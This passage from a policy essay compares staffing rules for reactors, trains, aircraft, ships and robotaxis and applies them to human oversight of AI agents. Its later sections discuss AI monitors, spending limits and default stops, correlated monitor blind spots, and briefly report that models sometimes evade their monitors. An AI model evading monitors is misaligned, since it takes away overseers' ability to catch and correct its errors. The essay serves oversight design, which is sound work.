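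These conditions proved useful before the review was over. The simulator represented modules that each produced 50 megawatts, but NuScale was by then planning a 60-megawatt version, and nobody yet knew whether the extra power would create new tasks for the operators. The NRC relied on the conditions instead of making NuScale repeat every test. They would require further analysis if operating the more powerful design required more of the crew.

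NuScale made a similar case for dropping the shift technical advisor, an interim safeguard that had lasted forty years. It reviewed the 32 tasks it had originally given to that post, found that most duplicated the supervisor's work, and reassigned the rest. It also argued that operators now have better training than in 1979. The NRC agreed but said that better training was not enough on its own to justify removing the post. The NRC also considered the improved displays, the lack of urgent tasks, a second senior operator who could check the supervisor's decisions, and the time available to telephone an engineer.

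In an NRC transcript, a member of the agency's advisory committee says that many members were confused about who did what in the earlier crew of six. The approval lets a future owner use NuScale's analysis to apply for an exemption, but it does not grant one. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the plan among the documents for a later version of the reactor, and in its review of that version the NRC noted that the control room's design was not yet complete. No NuScale plant has started generating electricity, so a crew of three has not yet run twelve reactors in a working plant.

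### From exemption to ordinary rule

In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of rules that it said would make licensing advanced reactors faster, simpler and cheaper while keeping safety the priority (NRC, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes that the rules are optional and took effect on 29 April. A company that chooses them doesn't need an exemption from the 1983 table, because the table doesn't apply.

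The company must instead submit a staffing plan. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets the requirements for the plan. If a plant relies on its operators in an accident, the plan must describe how their numbers, positions and qualifications will be sufficient to maintain the plant's safety functions, and the company must support this with human factors analysis. The NRC approves the plan as part of the operating licence. *Facility licensee requirements*, also in the eCFR, then requires the company to maintain the staffing described in the plan.

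Analysis therefore still produces a minimum number of staff, but one specific to each plant. An inspector can check the roster against it, just as an inspector in California can count the patients on a ward. The NRC's reviewers also have to confirm that the minimum appears somewhere binding, such as the plant's technical specifications, so that a manager can't quietly change it. A law on AI agents could likewise use analysis to set the number and a simple count to enforce it.

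The NRC reused much of the 2005 document in its guidance for Part 53 and told its reviewers to read "staffing plan" where the text had "exemption request". The method for granting exceptions thus became an ordinary way to license a plant. In 2005 an applicant had to show safety comparable to what the existing rule provided, whereas under Part 53 it has to show that its staffing is sufficient. This change makes sense for a reactor that has little in common with the plants of 1983, but the new standard is less definite and leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

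In public comments on the rules, some in the industry complained that the requirements were open-ended and had no discernible criteria for acceptance (NRC, 2026). The NRC replied that it could not write specialised criteria for every possible design and that its guidance filled in the details. A company may well prefer a known staffing minimum, even one that is a little high, to a long argument with a regulator.

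Part 53 also covers plants that need no human help in an accident. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out five criteria for them. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and no credible human error may disable its protective features. The second requirement matters because an automated system that is safe when left alone can still fail if someone makes a mistake.

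The rules set no ratio, but these plants' staffing plans must still provide enough licensed operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, and somebody must be responsible for the plant at all times. In both classes of plant, the operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are.

The eCFR permits a reactor to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, for example when demand for electricity rises, without an operator approving each change. The condition is that either an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse an unsafe request.

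The rules also allow for remote work. The NRC tells applicants to explain any plan to control several sites from one room, and to describe portable devices that let staff monitor the plant from elsewhere. The engineer who advises the crew may be off site and may serve several plants at once. If the engineer serves several plants, they must have the same or a similar design, and the applicant must study the engineer's workload. The engineer needs the same displays as the crew, or similar data, and two means of communication that a single event is unlikely to disable together. The NRC has previously accepted a maximum response time of ten minutes for the engineer, compared with California's 30-second standard for robotaxi operators. The longer limit is reasonable because the engineer advises on problems outside the crew's training and doesn't operate the plant.

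An industry commenter asked for a clearer way to run several remote plants from one centre. The NRC replied that an operator could already obtain a licence covering all of a company's comparable reactors. One person may therefore be responsible for several plants, but each applicant has to work out how many and prove it. No plant yet operates under Part 53, so there is no record of how strict the NRC will be.

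### Trains

Most American freight trains have a crew of two, an engineer who drives and a conductor, largely because union contracts require it. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) made two people the legal minimum for most trains. A railway that wanted to use one person generally had to apply for special approval and submit a risk assessment for public comment. Some small railways that already ran trains with one person could continue if they met certain conditions, including having a working alerter, which stops the train if the driver doesn't respond.

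When the FRA first proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics to show whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. Supporters of two-person crews often cite the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train rolled away and killed 47 people after its only crew member had parked it for the night. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

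In 2019 the FRA treated the lack of data as a reason not to adopt the rule, because it thought a regulator should have evidence before imposing a minimum. In 2024 it treated the same lack of data as a reason against one-person trains, because a railway now had to show that they were safe. Neither position is unreasonable, but under the second, a railway that may not run one-person trains can't collect much evidence about them. Special approval can solve this problem if the regulator allows limited trials and publishes the results.

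Railways challenged the rule in court soon after the FRA issued it, so its 2024 terms may no longer apply. They still show how much depends on who has the burden of proof. Legislators considering AI agents will probably have little data too, and will have to decide whether to resolve uncertainty in favour of the company or the people its agents might harm.

### Flight decks

Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, who managed fuel, engines and electrical systems from a separate panel. As automation took over this work, manufacturers designed aircraft for two pilots, and pilots' unions objected. A task force appointed by President Ronald Reagan concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new airliners.

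Manufacturers had to show that the smaller crew could manage the workload, as American certification rules still require. Unlike NuScale, they also had years of experience to draw on, because smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 had been flying with two pilots since the 1960s. The two-pilot crew went from exception to norm, and new airliners no longer have a seat for a flight engineer.

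The next proposal was to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other stayed alone at the controls. Researchers studied the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and reported in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show it to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that no colleague would notice the pilot's errors, and that a pilot who had just woken up might be slow to take over. EASA turned instead to cockpit technology that might make two-pilot flights safer.

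Supporters of the change had to prove that it would be equally safe, and they could not. The manufacturers had in effect proved this for the removal of the flight engineer. Machines had taken over most of the flight engineer's work, but no machine can yet fully do the second pilot's job of checking the first pilot and taking over if necessary. Overseers of AI agents are there for much the same reason as the second pilot. A company that wanted fewer overseers would have to show what else would catch the errors they catch now, not just that they are usually idle.

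### Ships

Shipping has relied on approved staffing for decades, with worse results. A ship's owner proposes a minimum crew, and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, approves it and issues a certificate. International rules don't fix the size of the crew, but the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, publishes staffing principles that cover factors such as the ship's size, equipment and trade.

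The owner formally bears the burden of proof, but it also chooses the flag state. Countries earn fees from registering ships, and an owner who finds one country too strict can often move to another, so regulators have a reason to accept optimistic calculations. AI companies could also choose a lenient regulator if each state or country approved staffing plans on its own terms and recognised the others' approvals.

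The main safeguard is a rest requirement meant to limit fatigue. Seafarers must normally have at least ten hours' rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, and ships must keep records to prove it. *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020), a study from the World Maritime University in Sweden, reported that crews often falsified these records to show compliance, and linked the practice to crews too small for the work. Seafarers had little reason to record breaches, because doing so could cause trouble for them and the ship.

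False records also hide errors in the original staffing calculation. If a crew of fifteen works far too many hours but reports enough rest, the next owner with a similar ship can cite that ship as proof that fifteen is enough. An AI company's records could mislead a regulator just as badly if overseers under pressure approved cases after ten seconds but left each window open for two minutes to make the log look like a record of careful review.

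The IMO has been preparing a code for autonomous ships, and planned to issue a voluntary version in 2026 and bring a binding one into force in 2032. The drafts require every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, but the master may be on shore. Somebody will have to decide how many ships one master can look after, and flag states that compete for business may not be the best judges.

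### When a smaller crew is justified

Exemptions seem safest where people no longer need to do the work. Most of the flight engineer's tasks went to machines, and NuScale's reactors need almost nothing from their operators in an emergency. Exemptions seem riskier when the same work remains and fewer people have to do it faster, as on many ships. A regulator of AI agents could ask for a list of what each removed overseer used to do and who or what does it now. The case for an exemption would be weak if the remaining overseers were simply expected to absorb the work.

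A gradual reduction in staffing is harder to notice than a sudden one. The rules that applied to NuScale could have required twelve people at the controls. NuScale first planned for six licensed operators, then for three. As part of its case for three, it ran the smaller crew through its old scenarios, and the results generally matched those of the earlier tests. There is nothing wrong with that comparison, and the NRC had much other evidence. But a company that always compares its next crew with its last one can pass every test while the standard falls a little each time. The remedy is a fixed measure. An AI company could plant known bad cases, chosen by a regulator, in its overseers' queue and report how many they catch. If three people catch fewer than six did, the company should not be able to dismiss the difference as small and use the lower figure as its new baseline.

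Exemptions also need an end date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC offered nuclear plants exemptions from its limits on working hours. Plants had to notify the agency at least 24 hours before exceeding the limits, as Patel reported in *Power* magazine. The NRC considered each request separately and granted exemptions for 60 days, after which it might consider another period. These exemptions concerned worker fatigue rather than crew size, but the time limit is worth copying. California's hospital waivers caused more suspicion, partly because the public could not see them.

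For AI agents, an expiry date alone would not be enough, because a company can change its model in an afternoon. The NRC took more than eleven months to review NuScale's plan, and few AI companies would still be running the same system after a review that long. A plan could deal with this by setting limits on the work instead of describing the software. The invented company, for example, has 1,000 customer-service agents and 180 escalations an hour, which thirty people handle at ten minutes each. Its approval might hold only while escalations stayed at or below 180 an hour. If a new model raised them to 250, the company would need 42 people and would have to run fewer agents until it had them. The company could apply for a smaller crew if the new model lowered escalations to 90, but it would first have to show that the agents were making fewer mistakes and not just reporting fewer.

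That last point would need a competent regulator, and there are far more companies with AI agents than reactor designs. A year-long review of every online shop would be absurd. Individual approval makes most sense for large fleets and for agents that can do serious damage. Smaller operators could follow a standard plan or a simple minimum unless they wanted to prove they needed fewer people.

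## The case for limiting and monitoring agents by machine instead of counting staff

NuScale won approval for a crew of three mainly because its reactors reach a safe state without human action. Some researchers, AI companies and security specialists want similar built-in safety for AI agents. They argue that safety depends on what an agent is able to do and how quickly software can detect and stop a mistake, and that a rule about the number of people on duty controls neither.

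### Why headcount may be the wrong thing to regulate

Agents produce more than people can read. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that monitoring agents' actions by hand "almost certainly won't scale". Its example was a reviewer checking more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

The problem also extends to non-technical work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that a non-technical employee at the company, which makes the Claude models, would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. One full-time reader could therefore cover two such employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 3,500. Even if the engineers' agents wrote no more than anyone else's, the company would need about 1,750 full-time readers.

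Agents can also start other agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to "sub-agents". If each of an overseer's 20 agents starts 24 more, the overseer is responsible for 500 agents, but the company may still report a ratio of 1:20.

Adding overseers may also do nothing to limit the damage from a fault. Suppose a bad update makes the invented company's 1,000 customer-service agents refund £99 in every conversation. The company holds only refunds above £100 for approval, so none of these would reach an approver. At 6,000 conversations an hour, the agents would refund £594,000 in the first hour, however many approvers were on duty. If the payment software capped the whole fleet's refunds at £9,000 an hour, it would stop them in under a minute.

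Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a more general reason for such limits. Because an agent plans as it runs, its designers can't list everything it might try, but they can limit its permissions and the resources it uses. Foster treats these "resource budgets" as a basic part of an agent's design, and human oversight as a problem of allocating attention. A staffing law could guarantee that people are available to oversee agents, but it wouldn't direct their attention to the cases that need it.

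TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, says that security experts don't always recommend relying on human approval at companies that will soon run thousands of agents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has advised policymakers to expand monitoring of agents already in use and warned them against requiring manual approval for every action, which it says adds friction without necessarily improving safety.

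Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in rules that don't make customers hire people. Anthropic's warning is also only an argument against requiring people to approve everything. A law could require enough people to investigate alarms without requiring anyone to approve routine actions.

### How a layered system handles one refund

Suppose a customer tells one of the company's agents that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund £80. In a layered system, the agent can't move the money itself. It sends a request to the payment software, which first checks the agent's permissions. These might allow refunds only to the customer in the current conversation, only to the card that paid for the order, and for no more than the order cost. If a fraudster has talked the agent into paying someone else's account, the software rejects the request. Because this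 check is ordinary code, persuasive wording has no effect on it.

The software then adds the £80 to running totals for the agent and the fleet. If either total exceeds its limit, the software holds further payments until a person finds out why.

Next, a second AI model, the monitor, examines the request and the conversation. It may also examine the text that the agent's model generated while planning the refund. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another in this way, alongside traditional security monitoring. The monitor might score each request for suspicion. The software would then pay refunds with low scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to an overseer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as a way to trigger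 automated safeguards or human review.

If the customer's photograph shows a different lamp from the one in the order, the monitor flags the mismatch, and an overseer compares the two and decides. If no overseer answers within fifteen minutes, a default stop applies, so no money moves and the agent tells the customer that the refund will take longer. A shortage of overseers then causes slow refunds instead of wrong ones. The default stop is probably the best argument for the third view, because it makes safety depend much less on whether the company has estimated its staffing correctly.

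After approval, the company could hold the payment for an hour before releasing it to the bank, so that it could still cancel the payment if an alarm came late. It can't do this with every action. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, so an agent that sends sensitive emails needs stricter checks beforehand.

People do most of their work before or after the refund. They choose the permissions and spending limits, set the score at which the monitor passes a case on, and decide whether to restart the agents after a stop. They also audit finished conversations. People already divide work with coding agents in a similar way. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in those sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions, according to Timewell, a Japanese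 company. These people were directing their own agents rather than overseeing a company's fleet.

A refund is an easy case, because ordinary code can check the amount and the recipient, and a delay does little harm. A coding agent is harder to restrict because it needs permission to change many files, and no simple rule separates a good change from a harmful one. Its safety therefore depends much more on the monitor. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. If it halts halfway through moving a hospital's records, it may leave doctors with neither the old system nor the new one. Its designers have to give it a safe state to return to, and if they can't, someone has to be available when it needs help.

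### What AI companies do with their own agents

The leading AI companies run many agents in-house. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for these agents, and that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on the human side of agent oversight. By its count, agents' working hours exceeded employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents, building tools that show what they are doing, and writing their standing instructions, rose from 10% to 22%. This rise took six months, according to Neely (2026) in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*.

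The 22% is a share of sessions, not the share of working time that employees spend on oversight. In each of these sessions the employee is using Claude, for instance to build a dashboard that tracks other agents. The figure gives some support to the third view, since Anthropic's employees are using AI to help them manage AI, but it also suggests that more automation has created more management work. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) relates the report to cognitive systems engineering, a field of safety science whose central idea is that automation changes the work people do and doesn't simply reduce it. The change had begun by December 2025, when Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported a shift towards managing AI systems.

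Wilmers and colleagues also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and they call human attention the bottleneck. This doesn't show that Anthropic has too few overseers, though a supporter of staffing rules might take it as proof. Neely points out that the figure would include time when an agent sat idle overnight because someone had gone home, and Hochstein adds that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent also does no damage while it waits for permission, so the 80% measures delay rather than danger. One employee's description of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" is more worrying, because someone with that many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

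None of these figures measures how many people are on call at night to stop an agent, or how many hours a week they spend on alarms. It is unclear whether any leading AI company has committed to such numbers in a safety framework (its published policy for managing dangerous capabilities) or a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model). However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that the public track how well AI companies oversee their agents, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how companies use their computing power.

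### Monitors that miss the same mistakes

A monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it watches, especially if both run on the same model. A forged receipt that fools the agent may well fool the monitor too.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the company's agents attempt six harmful actions an hour, day and night, and the monitor misses one in ten. About 14 a day get through. A second monitor that also misses one in ten would reduce this to one or two a day if its misses were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 14 if it missed the same cases. Real monitors probably fall in between, and a company won't know where until it tests them together.

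Neely recommends running the second check on a different system and keeping a short list of actions that never get automatic approval. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so using a different supplier doesn't guarantee that the second check is independent. Permissions and spending limits are better protection because they don't depend on a model's judgement. The forged receipt might deceive every model in the system, but the payment software would still block a refund of more than the price of the lamp.

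monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test their monitoring. A company would have to show, among other things, that monitors cover every place where it uses agents internally, that they would detect an agent running outside its controls, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The first pilot towards this arrangement is with OpenAI.

Even a monitor that passes such tests may not stay reliable. Recent system cards report that models sometimes evade the systems that monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which examined results from AISI's pre-release tests of advanced models, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A law that relied on monitors alone could therefore become less protective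 with each new generation of models, even if every company complied.

Hiring more overseers wouldn't solve this problem if they saw only the cases the monitor sent them. Random audits avoid this weakness but are slow to reveal rare failures. The company's auditors check 1% of conversations, so they would see one of the 14 daily failures about once a week. That might be enough to show that the monitor had a fault, but by then the agents would have completed nearly a hundred harmful actions.

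### Who answers the alarms

Automated monitoring still needs people, and the number depends on how often the monitor raises a false alarm. If the company's monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it produces about 60 false alarms an hour along with five real ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy eleven people. That is far fewer than the hundred needed to watch every conversation live, and a second automated check could reduce the number further. The company could also reduce it by setting the monitor to flag only the most suspicious conversations, but the monitor would then miss more of the harmful ones.

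Default stops make a delay safer only when the alarm comes before the action. If a monitor detects that an agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger an hour ago, halting the agent prevents another leak, but someone still has to find out whose addresses it sent, warn those customers and check whether other agents have the same fault. A law based on machine limits would still need to require people on call who can investigate. It might not need to require more of them for each added agent, since an inquiry into one fault can cover the whole fleet.

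### When a staffing cut looks like better automation

A company that cuts its alarm team from eleven people to five may say that its new monitor raises fewer false alarms. An outsider who sees only the number of alarms can't tell whether this is true or the monitor is just less sensitive, which would also reduce the number of alarms.

Supporters of machine limits can fairly reply that a fixed headcount doesn't prevent this either. The company could keep all eleven people, make the monitor less sensitive and give the team other work. Testing both monitors on known bad cases, as one would test overseers, would be a better safeguard. If the new monitor catches as many as the old one and raises fewer false alarms, the company has a good argument for a smaller team.

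An outsider would have to run that test or check its results, and outside reviewers' access has so far depended on terms agreed with the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR, the testing organisation that produced that review, had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

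That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, but secrecy would also be a problem for the oversight of agents. A full description of a monitor would help competitors and anyone trying to get past it. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. A law could give a regulator's inspectors similar access, require them to keep what they learn confidential, and let them run their own test cases through the monitors in daily use.

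## What robotaxi fleets show about staffing ratios

Robotaxis are the closest thing yet to a test of staffing rules for AI agents. A robotaxi company runs hundreds or thousands of vehicles, with a much smaller remote staff who respond to the vehicles' requests for help and talk to the emergency services. The vehicles share software, as copies of an AI agent do, so a situation that one can't handle may leave hundreds needing help at once, whereas patients on a hospital ward rarely all get worse at the same time.

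China set a staffing ratio, and California set a time limit for answering emergency calls. Many companies have the vehicle stop by default if no one responds. Interiano (2026) tells a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no remote specialist answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### China's ratio of one to three

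The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis run with no staff on board, but only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The operator must have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. These officers must know the routes and be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and lorries should have one "in principle".

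The guidelines also require a safety plan that covers staffing, known risks and emergency procedures. The operator must submit the plan to the local transport, police and emergency departments. It must also retrain its officers whenever the driving software changes. Vehicles must record their operating data, including any remote control commands, and send the most important data to the authorities in real time. A city could in principle use these records to find out how often officers take over.

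The guidelines don't explain why the number is three. Human Progress, an American website, attributes the ratio partly to traffic safety and partly to fear of job losses among millions of taxi drivers. At 1:3, a company with 3,000 taxis on the road needs 1,000 officers on duty, which takes about 5,000 employees to cover every hour of the week. The company saves at most two-thirds of the labour of ordinary taxis, which need one driver each.

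The ministry's trial guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements but don't mention looser ones. Human Progress writes that the ratio has since loosened, but it is unclear which cities now allow more vehicles per officer or what evidence they asked for.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has far fewer staff per vehicle. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles in six American cities, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

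Assistants work in a shared pool rather than each watching a fixed set of cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to the pool, and software assigns it to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant looks at the scene and answers or suggests a path. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting autonomously, and it often resolves the situation before the answer arrives. It can also reject the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, after which the assistant returns to the pool.

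The 1:43 ratio overstates how many people are available for routine questions. The 70 people it counts include the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

The other correction works in the opposite direction, because not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. That averages only eight miles an hour per car over the whole week, so many must be parked or charging at any given time. If a car averages 16 miles an hour while in service (an invented figure), about 1,500 are running at a typical time and the ratio is nearer 1:21. A law that set a ratio would have to specify whether to count all the cars a company owns or only those it is running.

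In its letter, Waymo also explains roughly how it decides on staffing. It tracks requests by city and time of day and forecasts how many people it will need. Requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and Waymo expects staffing to change accordingly. This resembles the calculation that the American nuclear regulator requires from reactor companies, except that Waymo doesn't describe any regulator checking it. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the programme in 2025. As Waymo describes it, the audit covered training, working practices and whether staff were really giving advice rather than driving, but not whether 70 people were enough.

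### Why the two ratios measure different work

A Chinese safety officer must be ready to take control of any of three cars but can drive only one at a time, so if two need a driver at the same moment, one has to wait. A Waymo assistant answers a question and is then free to help another car, while the first car's driving system still handles collision avoidance. Because the jobs differ, the fourteenfold gap in staffing doesn't show that Waymo has too few people or that China requires too many.

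Other American companies fall in between. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

The line between advising and driving is also disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a person who supplies even one additional input may count as a driver. On this view, a Waymo car could drop to "Level 2", the industry term for driver assistance that a human must supervise, for a few tens of seconds during a request for help. If a regulator agreed, Waymo's assistants would look more like Chinese safety officers, at least during the request.

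### What seven companies would not disclose

To judge whether 1:43 is safe, a regulator would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

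Their reasons varied. Waymo wrote that the figures would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. It added that little can be learned about its cars from the raw number of requests, since the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited trade secrets, security and privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that its operational details are proprietary. Motional and Zoox gave no reason in their letters.

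May Mobility's objection is the most reasonable, but a regulator could resolve it by defining what to count. Without a shared definition, a company that counts every request would unfairly look worse than one that counts only those a person answered. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the figures from a regulator, which can keep them confidential, and Waymo itself objected to publishing them "without legal assurance of proper protections". Waymo clearly has the figures, because it uses them to set its staffing. It also treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, although its letter includes both numbers needed to calculate it roughly.

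Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 only about 6% did, because its cars had become better at going round them. A staffing ratio based on the 2022 work would have been out of date by 2026. These percentages are shares of sessions, so we can't tell from them whether the total number of sessions rose or fell.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using overseas staff, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It worries about connection delays, which are typically 250 milliseconds one way from abroad and 150 from Waymo's American centres. The difference would matter a great deal for remote driving, which research cited by the office suggests can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, but it matters much less for advice that takes several seconds to give. Waiting for an assistant to become available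 can take far longer than either connection delay.

A more serious problem is that remote assistants can give wrong answers. Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. More staff might have prevented this if the assistant was rushed, but there is no evidence that they were. A rule covering only response times would not have caught the mistake.

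### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the event, the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars can do this without help, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

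On an ordinary day few traffic lights are out, so the cars rarely need to request confirmation. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and the requests arrived in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, and Waymo accepts that the delays added to the congestion.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. That is about one stop for every four or five dark junctions they crossed, although ordinary traffic jams may have caused some of the stops. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive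 to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Neither account mentions a collision.

A team that copes well every other day can fall this far behind when requests surge. Suppose each assistant normally gets 20 minutes of requests an hour. If requests quadruple, 80 minutes of work arrive every hour, and after three hours the assistant is an hour behind. The backlog continues after the lights come back on, until the staff have worked through it or the cars no longer need the answers.

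Waymo's post doesn't give the number of people on duty that day, so outsiders can't tell how much of the backlog came from understaffing. The company blames the confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted to the larger one. In response, it began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders, but it didn't mention hiring more assistants.

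The software change may well be the better remedy, since it removes the cause of the spike, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions. To judge whether that is safe, a regulator would need to know how often assistants had told a car not to go. If they almost never did, the confirmations wasted time, but if they did so once in every hundred requests, the change has removed a useful check.

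### California's answer

California had begun to deal with unanswered calls before the blackout. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the companies, approved detailed rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, remote staff who can see the vehicle's situation have had to answer the line within 30 seconds whenever a vehicle is on a public road. The same limit applies when an official uses the voice link at the car.

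According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

The rules also set standards for remote staff. Assistants must have training and a driving licence, and they must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from first responders. Remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle in real time, also need an individual permit and must have held a licence for three years. The state accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles.

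Six months before the blackout, San Francisco's transport agency objected in comments on the draft rules that they set no ratio of staff to vehicles and no limit on how many vehicles one remote driver could operate at a time (SFMTA, 2025). It also wanted companies to report whether they met the 30-second limit.

The California DMV, by contrast, dropped draft requirements for companies to specify how many people would deal with stopped vehicles, where those people were and how quickly they would respond. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* cites the "dynamic nature" of supporting vehicles in different conditions. The department also dropped a proposal for individual permits for assistants, partly because staff turnover is high. It can still ask a company about particular incidents.

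The DMV rejected a different numerical rule in similar terms. Members of the public had proposed hearings for companies with more than three accidents, and the DMV answered that it could act on unsafe patterns without "numeric caps or fixed event triggers". It would probably respond to a demand for a ratio in much the same way.

Its reasoning is fair about headcount, because the right number of staff depends on the city, the hour and the software. It is less convincing about response times. A company may need 20 people one month and 12 the next to reach a stopped car within ten minutes, but a ten-minute wait delays an ambulance behind the car by the same amount in both months.

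The 30-second rule covers calls from officials, not requests from cars. A handful of people could have answered the 31 calls on the day of the blackout, so a company could comply with few staff while hundreds of its cars waited for help. Answering a call quickly also doesn't move a car. SFMTA describes an earlier incident in which firefighters found as many as five or six robotaxis lined up near an overturned vehicle. The firefighters couldn't quickly confirm that each car would stay where it was, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and their patients. Even if the company answered every call immediately, firefighters would still have to ask about each car.

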